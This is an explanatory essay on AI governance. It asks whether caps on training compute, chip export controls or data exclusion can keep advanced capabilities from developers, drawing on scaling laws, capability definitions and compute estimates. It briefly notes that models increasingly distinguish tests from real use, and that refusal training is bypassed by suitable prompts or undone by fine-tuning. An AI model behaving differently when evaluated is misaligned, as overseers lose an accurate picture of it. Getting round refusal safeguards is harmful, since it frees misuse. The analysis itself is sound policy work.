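# Whether restricting training data or compute can constrain advanced AI capabilities

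## Training inputs and the argument for restricting them

Developers build advanced AI models from data and computing power ("compute"), using their own expertise and methods. Several proposals for restraining advanced AI would limit one of these two inputs. Some would cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model, some would keep AI chips away from certain countries, and some would leave chosen material out of the training data. All are based on the expectation that a model trained without enough of the restricted input will lack some capability. A capability here is something a system would succeed at if someone competently tried to get it to, whether or not it does so in ordinary use.

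### How training works

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software sets the weights by adjusting them in very small steps, each in the direction that would have reduced the model's last error.

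Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text, and the software then changes the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and developers average this over a large sample. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so these two models would have perplexities of 2 and 10.

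All training after that is post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts, such as a program that passes its tests. Running the finished model is called inference. A model can use more compute at this stage too, by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

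The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining as "particularly sensitive" to policies on access to compute and data because it uses so much of both. It also finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used. A limit on pretraining therefore affects the stage that uses the most compute and data, but some of the gains now come from other stages.

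### Counting compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. Chip makers quote a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

A short formula gives a good estimate of that total, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out where it comes from. Call the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. As a token passes forward through the network, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to change the weights requires a pass backward through the network, at about twice the cost, or 4N. That is 6N for each token, and over the whole dataset

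C ≈ 6ND.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a convenient case, because Meta published the numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches Meta's own figure. It is nearly four times the 10^25 FLOP at which extra duties begin under the European Union's AI Act. It is also well short of the largest training run that the research group Epoch AI lists as known, xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. By Epoch AI's estimate, the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

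Someone who does not know N and D can estimate training compute from the chips used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The chip-based method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed achieved. The Commission's worked example uses an Nvidia H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes it achieves half of that. On those assumptions, Llama 3.1-405B would need about 21 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for three months.

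Inference takes far less compute per token than training because it needs only the forward pass. For Llama 3.1-405B, 2N is about 8 × 10^11 operations. Dividing 6ND by 2N shows that training took as much compute as generating 3D tokens, here some 47 trillion. A popular service can eventually generate that many, but a single user never will. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. This difference is a large part of why proposals focus on training. Once the weights exist, anyone with a copy can run them on hardware that is very hard to detect.

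For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for any one token, N in the formula should count only the parameters active per token. *UberWeb* (2026), which describes a multilingual training dataset, uses this count when comparing models. Published compute totals also tend to cover only the final pretraining run. The European Commission also counts fine-tuning and the compute spent generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes failed experiments and the compute behind a "teacher" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation). A model's official total can therefore omit compute that contributed much to its capability.

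### Why regulators look to inputs

Regulating dangerous capabilities directly is difficult because developers can reliably establish what a model can do only after they have built it, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. Even then, scores shift with small changes in the wording of a question, or rise because the test questions were in the training data. Tests can show that a model has a capability much more easily than that it lacks one, and later fine-tuning may bring out something the testers missed. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of a global "pause button" for AI, bases its case for compute limits on the related point that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones,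 though it concedes that compute is only an indirect proxy for risk.

Compute, by contrast, is something developers budget for before they start. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why governments can control it. A large cluster is hard to hide because 20,000 H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Whoever has the chips can prevent others from using them, and two users cannot have the same chip-hour. Chips can also be counted, and very few firms make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only ASML could supply.

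Data and algorithms seem much harder to restrict than compute. Once someone has published a dataset or a method, copies cost almost nothing, and taking down the original does not remove them. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. They rate compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability, and concentration of supply, and data high on none of these. The ratings are judgments, not measurements, though it is hard to dispute that chips are easier to restrict than files.

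Compute can be counted, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on figures that developers or cloud companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. He also thinks that chip manufacturing won't stay this concentrated for much longer.

All of these properties concern whether a government *can* withhold compute. A larger gap in the case is that they leave open whether withholding it would remove the capability the government is worried about.

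### The argument in four premises

Suppose a government wants some set of developers to lack a capability, and proposes to limit an input to training. For the limit to work, four things have to be true:

1. Dependence: without enough of the input, the capability would be absent.
2. No substitute: nothing else within the developers' reach can make up for the missing input.
3. Exclusion: the government can withhold the input from the developers it means to restrain.
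4. Duration: the limit holds long enough to matter.

General-purpose models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, but this correlation does not show that every dangerous capability depends on large amounts of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how researchers modified MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Some specialised scientific models take so little compute to train that a cap designed for chatbots would not affect them.

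The question of substitutes is easy to overlook, because a test that removes one input usually holds everything else fixed. A small result from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* shows what can go wrong. Near the end of pretraining, Meta's researchers added practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on the first and 6.4% on the second, while the 405-billion-parameter model barely changed. An experimenter who looked only at the small model would have concluded that those problems were an important ingredient. The large model had evidently got the same skill from elsewhere, perhaps from its greater size, perhaps from the quarter of its pretraining data that was already mathematics and reasoning. (It may also have had less room to improve, so this is an illustration and not much of a proof.)

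Of the argument's premises, exclusion is where compute looks strongest and data weakest. Exclusion can still fail for compute if smugglers move chips to places without records or if developers learn to spread one training run over many small, unmonitored clusters. According to Barnett, the success of a training threshold depends on advanced models requiring large clusters that can be monitored, and on any model trainable below the threshold being harmless. The second condition is much harder to guarantee because it must hold for every method anyone might find for doing more with less compute.

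A limit can lapse because governments abandon it, or it can remain law while better methods gradually make it ineffective. The premises also interact. When a new method halves the compute that a capability requires, the existing cap becomes looser. More clusters are also then large enough to reach that capability, so it becomes harder to exclude people.

### Three aims

How long a limit must hold depends on its purpose. Some advocates want to prevent a capability from ever appearing. Others want to delay it so that safety research, law or defences have time to catch up. A third, narrower aim is to block one capability while allowing the rest, as when a developer removes dangerous biology from the training data, or to deny one actor what others may have, as with export controls on chips. These aims share much of the same enforcement mechanisms. Barnett notes that a government needs largely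 the same monitoring whether it wants to halt AI development, slow it or steer it. But a limit that achieves one aim may do little for another.

Suppose a capability requires 10^27 FLOP with present methods, and governments everywhere cap training at 10^25, a hundredth of that. If better methods cut the compute required by a factor of *g* each year, the capability comes within the cap after ln(100)/ln(*g*) years. Barnett cites estimates of *g* ranging from 3 to 60. The capability would come within the cap after 4.2 years if *g* is 3, and after a little over 13 months if *g* is 60.

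A cap would give a government two years to prepare at the slow rate but not at the fast one. It would not prevent the capability permanently at either rate unless the government kept lowering the cap or also restricted research. Barnett thinks some restriction on research would be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past improvements in method developers could still have made under various caps. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically, though they may delay dangerous systems that can be trained within the caps.

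The same cap is the wrong instrument for a government that wants to keep the capability from one particular rival, because it restricts domestic developers just as much. Export controls fit that purpose better, but they leave everyone else free to build the model, and the rival could then steal or download the finished weights or imitate the model.

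## What it means for a capability to be located in weights, data or compute

People often say that a capability is "in the weights", that it "comes from the data", or that it is "just compute". These phrases are too imprecise for checking whether a capability depends on training data or compute. That requires a definition of capability that does not change with the details of a test, and a way to separate what a capability consists of from what caused it.

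### Capability as a disposition

A capability is like a disposition, a property that concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. Fragility is a disposition, and a glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that two objects can differ in their dispositions purely because of things they might do but never have done. Similarly, a language model that can translate Finnish has that capability while it is writing Python, and even while nobody is running it.

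*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts to AI an old philosophical analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Slightly simplified, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its outputs reliably succeed at X across relevant questions when they are best explained as attempts at X. Calling an output an "attempt" does not imply that the model has a mind. The "model" is only the architecture and the weights, while the prompt, the procedure for picking tokens and any surrounding software are background conditions.

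The word "reliably" rules out luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random. It could produce any text, including a correct proof, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 100-token answer is 1 in 10^500.

The clause about background conditions separates capability from observed performance. A few worked examples in the prompt, or an instruction to reason step by step, can raise a model's score without changing its weights, so a low score may result from the prompt. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it has. According to Harding and Sharadin, worked examples work partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while step-by-step reasoning raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

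The clause about attempts deals with right answers reached in the wrong way. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly without adding anything. An evaluator can detect this by changing 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and by changing "+" to "plus", which should not. Harding and Sharadin also give the real case of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as counting shared words. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts failed.

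A low average can also hide whether a model has lost capability or reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an invented model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. At first, it solves nine tasks every time and never solves the tenth. If it later solves six every time and never solves the other four, it has lost capability. If it still solves each of the nine on some attempts but none of them on all four, it has lost reliability. Its average could be 60% in either case. How much reliability is needed depends on the use. A customer-service model that works one time in four is useless, but someone trying to break into a computer network may need only one success.

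Stored knowledge is also different from capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but still seems to know how to ski, and can teach it. Similarly, a model might recite a chemistry textbook but be unable to plan an experiment.

A model's capability is distinct from its tendency to use it. Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences between outputs, which, among other things, leads the chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model attempts harmful tasks, without changing how successful its attempts are. It changes the weights little compared with earlier training, suitable prompts get around it, and even benign fine-tuning can easily undo it.

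### Where the definition runs into trouble

It is hard to show by testing that a capability is absent, because the definition requires only that *some* set of conditions work, and evaluators can try only a few. The test for attempts is hard to apply to translation, where almost any change to the input is relevant and the evaluator has almost no irrelevant changes to compare. No behavioural test can distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions, so researchers would have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

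A harder problem comes from Keith Lehrer's work on human ability. He imagined a person with such a horror of red sweets that he cannot bring himself to choose one. This person would take a red sweet if he chose to, yet he is unable to. Similarly, suppose refusal training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin concede that the training would seem to have removed the ability, although it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. To fix this, they suggest that a model can do X only if some action by which it would do X is practically available to it, and they measure availability by how probable the relevant outputs are.

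For policy on training inputs, it seems safer to count a capability the model refuses to use as present whenever someone might get hold of the weights and retrain them. This raises the question of how much retraining still counts as elicitation. Strictly, Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model. But they also think that if a tiny amount of fine-tuning, compared with the original training, is enough to produce a skill, this is indirect evidence that the skill was already there. On that view, eliciting a capability differs from teaching it only in degree, and the compute used for fine-tuning is a rough measure of the difference.

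### Storage and causal dependence

A pane of tempered glass is strong because of stresses locked into its structure, which a factory created by heating the glass and cooling it quickly. Someone who asks where the strength comes from might mean the stresses or the process that created them. The difference matters because losing the factory would stop it from making more tempered glass but wouldn't weaken the panes it had already made.

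Philosophers use "the causal basis of a disposition" to mean the structure that makes a thing behave as it does. In a language model, that structure is the weights, arranged in their architecture. Anyone who copies them exactly gets whatever the model can do unaided. Researchers can sometimes locate a capability more precisely within the weights. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a view on which a model can add if any circuit inside it performs addition, even if that circuit is never active. Finding the circuit would show where the capability is stored, but not whether the model needed a million arithmetic problems to form it or would have formed it from almost any large body of text.

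Policy on inputs needs an answer to that causal question. Let K(D, C, M) be what a model can do after training on data D with compute C and methods M. The capability depends on the data if K(D′, C, M) falls short of K(D, C, M) for some other dataset D′. If a government restricts developers to D′, it also needs them to be unable to make up the difference with other compute or methods. K(D′, C′, M′) must therefore fall short of K(D, C, M) for every amount of compute C′ and every method M′ that developers could switch to.

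### Is it the dataset or the compute?

*The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (Betker, 2023) argues that nearly all models trained on the same dataset converge to the same point, given enough weights and training time. James Betker had spent nearly a year training image and other generative models at OpenAI, and wrote that his training runs looked strikingly alike. His examples are image generators. Some build an image by gradually removing noise and others produce it piece by piece, and their network designs differ, but he found that large enough ones produce the same images. He concluded that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour, and that everything else is a means of using compute to approximate the dataset. In his view, a name like "ChatGPT" or "Claude" refers to a dataset.

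Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had drawn what sounds like the opposite lesson from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective ..." Chess researchers spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-built knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually beats one that relies on what its designers know.

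The two arguments rest on different comparisons. Betker holds the dataset fixed, changes the architecture and finds little change. Every model in his comparison has "enough" weights and training time, so he does not test what happens when compute is scarce. Sutton lets compute grow over decades and compares general methods with methods built on human expertise. He does not compare compute with data, and in his account of speech recognition he credits greater computation "together with learning on huge training sets". Both can therefore be right, because a different dataset gives a different model when compute is ample, and more compute gives a better model when there is a suitable source of data.

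Betker's evidence is the weaker of the two because his post reports a practitioner's impression without measurements. Even if he is right, a capability may not need one particular dataset, since many datasets might each be enough to teach a model to program. Sutton's cases are chosen successes, and they concern which research strategy wins in the long run, not how much compute any given capability requires.

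Self-play also blurs the line between the two inputs, because a program that plays Go against itself uses compute to make its own data. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* keeps the data-first view by broadening what counts as a data source. It ties each milestone in AI to a new source used at scale, and for reasoning models the source is "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers that can check a model's answers. This describes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks reasonably well, but it makes the thesis much less useful to a regulator, who can hardly keep developers from using calculators, even if it is perhaps possible to keep a library from them.

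When inputs multiply each other, a capability also has no single location among them. Suppose a model's score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for data and one for compute. A developer raises both from 0.5 to 1, so the score rises from 0.25 to 1. If she improves data first, data adds 0.25 and compute then adds 0.5. In the opposite order, the amounts are swapped. Data therefore gets a third or two thirds of the credit, depending only on the order. Real inputs combine less neatly, but attempts to divide past progress between data and methods meet the same difficulty. A restriction still has a definite effect. In this example, halving either input halves the final score.

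### Four cases

Two architectures trained on the same dataset store what they learn in different weights, so in the storage sense the capability has two locations. If Betker is right, the capability still depends on the dataset and hardly at all on the choice between the architectures. But if one architecture needs 10^24 FLOP to reach the point where they converge and the other needs three times as much, only the first can reach it under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The choice of architecture then determines whether a model gets the capability, even though the convergence claim is still true.

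One set of weights can also behave very differently with and without time to reason. Harding and Sharadin treat this as one model under two sets of background conditions, so it has the capability in both cases but fails to show it in one. That is correct by definition, but it leaves out how much compute the model needs to succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, classes a task as feasible if a model's probability of producing a correct solution is far enough above zero for it to solve the task reliably within a finite compute budget. A model that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and over 99% in 500, though someone still needs a way to recognise the right answer. It therefore makes sense to state a capability together with a compute budget. The weights provide part of what is needed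 and inference compute provides the rest, which a cap on training does not limit. However, no realistic budget would make UNIFORM succeed, so training still determines what extra reasoning time can achieve.

A more awkward case is a model that has learned nothing about some rare disease but answers questions about it well with a medical textbook in its prompt. Harding and Sharadin's definition treats the prompt as a background condition, so it seems to imply that the model had the capability even before it was given the textbook. They exclude prompts that simply contain the answer, because the model is then repeating text instead of attempting the task. But that exclusion doesn't cover the textbook, because the model would give a different, correct answer to a different question about the disease.

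In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis considers a disc that looks yellow to him. He could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two together have a disposition, and in straightforward cases the choice does not matter. Similarly, a capability can be attributed to the model, the book or the pair, provided one says whether the model has the book. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures the difference such help makes to models that handle images as well as text. It compares a model's performance on a task with no help, with the prerequisites correctly supplied, and with false ones supplied. If a model scored 20% unaided and 85% with the right facts, it would mainly have lacked the facts. If it scored 25% even with them, it would have lacked the skill to use them. Leaving the disease out of the training data lowers the unaided score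 but may do very little to the score with the book, so the effect of that restriction depends on who can get the book.

Finally, suppose a developer finishes training a model and then destroys all its training data. The capability depended on those data, because different data would have produced a different model, but destroying them doesn't change what the finished model can do. The same is true of the training compute, which the developer has already used. Whoever has the weights still needs chips to run them, and more data and compute to train them further. Without the original data, the developer might also be unable to train the same model again from scratch, unless the finished model can write replacement training text. But once the weights exist, limits on the inputs that produced them can only affect models that nobody has trained yet.

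## How capability depends on training compute

Before a training run starts, developers can estimate fairly accurately the pretraining loss that a given amount of compute will produce, but they are much worse at estimating what the finished model will be able to do. A compute limit works only if less compute leads to a higher loss and the higher loss means that the model lacks a capability it would otherwise have had.

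### The scaling law

The estimates of loss come from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many smaller training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what name a novelist will give the next character. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. These terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively, at rates that depend on the exponents α and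 β.

Some of the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and then fitted the equation again. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors confirmed, and rounding had made the errors worse. The new estimate is

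L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Since training compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Under the refitted equation, the best balance is around 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used that ratio to train their large model, Chinchilla, although their published constants implied about 70.

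With 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N and compute is 120N². A budget of 10^24 FLOP therefore pays for a model of 91 billion parameters trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. Putting these numbers into the equation gives a loss of 1.960, and larger budgets give the following:

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from finite model | Extra loss from finite data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
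| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.074 | 0.068 | 1.960 |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 0.050 | 0.045 | 1.912 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 0.033 | 0.029 | 1.880 |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 0.022 | 0.019 | 1.859 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above E, so the reductions get smaller, from 0.048 to 0.032 to 0.021.

These figures are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. The 10^26 row extrapolates by a factor of about 2,000, because even a run that combined the largest model and the largest dataset in the original experiments would have used only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. E has a standard error of 0.03, but this doesn't affect the differences between rows. With the original constants, the loss falls from 1.90 to 1.80 between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, a somewhat larger drop than in the table.

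The general shape of this relationship has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its advice on dividing compute between parameters and data. *Skaling* (2026) found that the equation still fits several collections of training runs closely, but that a modified version usually extrapolates better. However, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in how researchers set up and fit these laws can lead to significantly different conclusions.

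### From loss to capability

A fall in loss from 1.96 to 1.88 raises the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct token from 14.1% to 15.3%. This small gain compounds over a passage, because the passage's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Over 1,000 tokens, the better model assigns the real text a probability more than 10^34 times higher.

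The average also doesn't show where the improvement occurs. Many tokens are easy, such as the second half of a common word, and two good models will predict them about equally well. Suppose that the whole fall of 0.08 came from one token in fifty. The loss on those tokens would have fallen by 4, enough to raise the probability of the correct token from 1% to 55%. If they were the tokens that state the result of a step in a calculation, the model would have gone from almost always wrong to right more than half the time. Real improvements are surely less concentrated than this, but they can still be uneven. Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point in his talk *Intuitions on Language Models* (Wei, 2024). He treats overall accuracy as a weighted sum of accuracies at many tasks, such as grammar, so the total can improve smoothly while a single task improves suddenly.

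Small gains have an even larger effect on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 85% of the time completes the task 4% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time.

Researchers call a capability "emergent" when performance stays near the level of guessing over a range of training compute and then rises sharply (Windows on Theory, *Emergent abilities and grokking*, 2023). Some critics think emergence is largely an illusion created by scoring. Progress in multi-step arithmetic looks sudden if only a perfect answer counts, but the probability of the correct answer may have been rising steadily. Wei discusses this objection in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* but does not find it convincing. The objection matters less for a government worried about misuse, because someone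 following a model's instructions for a dangerous procedure needs every step to work. The jump in successful completions is therefore real even if the underlying skill improved gradually. If the critics are right, though, evaluators who give partial credit could anticipate some jumps.

So far there is no general way to forecast specific abilities. A scaling law predicts average loss, but not which tokens will improve or how accurate each step of a given task must be. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but a forecast of overall strength doesn't show which abilities the model will have. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, puts even more weight on loss. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques in AI only harness an intelligence that comes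 from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

His post matched abilities to losses after the fact. According to *OpenAI publishes internal "perplexity" data on its large models* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI associates fluent conversation with a loss of about 0.99, effective step-by-step reasoning with 0.91, and transformative ability in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics with losses below 0.8. At about 0.76, which is 0.23 below the loss for fluent conversation, a model began solving a series of long-standing open mathematical problems. (OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they are not comparable with those in the table.) Later models also had much more training after pretraining, so lower loss doesn't explain all of their gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's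 response that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which losses. OpenAI expects further abilities at losses of around 0.7 but cannot say what they will be, and it has no tests for them.

### Compute and broad measures of capability

Researchers can also test whether compute predicts overall capability, rather than individual abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, a score of 158.6.

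Up to 2024, capability appears to have risen steadily as training compute grew. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that a straight line over time fits the index well for models that do not reason at length before answering. The compute used to train frontier models grew about fivefold a year in the same period, so each fivefold increase went with a roughly constant gain in score. But methods and datasets were improving too, and a trend over time cannot separate their effects from that of compute.

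Reasoning models then made a one-off jump and have since improved two to three times as fast as before, both on the index and on two other measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI links this to reinforcement learning and the extra compute models use while answering. A fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, shows no acceleration. Total training compute can therefore be a poor guide to the index even when pretraining loss follows its scaling law exactly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

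There is no good general figure for how much models trained with equal compute differ, because the leading developers usually keep their training compute secret. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is impressed by how well loss still tracks real-world performance, but would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP instead of dates.

Individual cases suggest that the scatter is large. Meta's LLaMA-13B (2023) had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about four times as much compute, yet LLaMA-13B beat it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A better balance between parameters and data does not explain this, because the refitted equation gives LLaMA-13B a slightly higher loss than GPT-3 (2.05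 against 2.01). Its advantage must have come from something the equation leaves out, such as better data or methods.

Recent frontier models show a similar spread. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the Claude figure includes post-training. According to *Anthropic says most Claude models this year used under 10^26 FLOPs* (Ifeng, 2026), McCandlish concluded that compute tracks the frontier less well than outsiders expect, though he still considers it an important basis for AI development. He has an interest in presenting his company as efficient, but he also said that Anthropic wants a lower regulatory threshold,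 which would cover more of its own models.

Compute therefore predicts loss well when the developer, method and kind of data stay the same, but it predicts capability much less reliably across developers and years.

### The Meek Models argument

If each increase in compute achieves less than the one before, the biggest spenders may not keep much of a lead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, work this out for two imaginary developers. The "meek" developer always spends $1,000 on training a model. The leader also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both train on the same kind of text, and both get a loss of

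L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The model assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year and that better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Both developers receive these gains in full. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

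A budget of $1,000 initially buys 10^20 FLOP, which leaves both developers 0.85 above the floor of 1.7. After *t* years, the gap between them is

0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

The gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. By year ten it is 0.09, even though the leader is then spending over $300 million on a model and the meek developer still only $1,000. By year twenty it is about 0.01. The meek developer keeps falling further behind in compute, but the leader has almost nothing left to gain, while shared progress keeps bringing the meek developer closer to the same floor.

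Taken literally, the assumed growth would put the leader's budget in year twenty at over $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy. This barely weakens the argument, because the gap hardly changes when Gundlach and colleagues assume instead that the leader's growth stalls after five years.

Gundlach and colleagues then convert loss into scores on MMLU, using an S-shaped curve. The two developers score about the same at first, then the leader pulls well ahead, and finally the scores converge. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. In real-world data, cheap commercial models have been catching up with the best ones on a harder version of MMLU, but a comparison of models by parameter count was inconclusive. They conclude that governments may have only a limited "governance window" in which a few large developers are clearly ahead, and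 that restricting total compute may not stop frontier capabilities from becoming widespread.

The calculation shows that losses converge, which is not quite the same as capabilities converging. Part of the case for treating them alike is a measure of how distinguishable two models are. It is the average number of tokens of ordinary human text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. This equals 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. For the 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP models in the table above, it is only 33 tokens, or a sentence or two. For a loss difference of 0.01, it is 265 tokens, still less than a page. Ordinary text is also a lenient test, because a difference confined to advanced chemistry would hardly show up in it.

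Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge much of this. A language model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict a small set of tokens, so a tiny change in average loss can accompany a new skill. A slight advantage may also decide who wins a contest. Their model assumes that everyone is approaching the same fixed body of human text, so they are unsure whether it applies to systems that learn from reinforcement learning or their own synthetic data. Frontier developers now rely heavily on both.

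Nobody knows where the floor is, either. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.80 to 0.75. If the floor is 0.70, the model has removed half of its remaining avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.30, it has removed only a tenth. Yang reports that OpenAI made the same point in its post, writing that a very small reduction in loss close to the floor could bring a large gain in intelligence. The Meek Models argument therefore seems strongest for tasks with a natural limit, such as answering exam questions or drafting routine letters, and weakest for tasks like finding a software flaw before a rival does, where the final gains in skill may matter most.

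### A compute cap with fixed methods

The Meek Models calculation gives a very different result if algorithms stop improving and the limit applies to operations instead of dollars. The meek developer then gets no benefit from better algorithms or cheaper chips, so its model's loss stays the same and the gap widens for as long as the leader adds compute. Diminishing returns slow the leader's progress, but the meek developer needs shared improvements in algorithms and chips to catch up.

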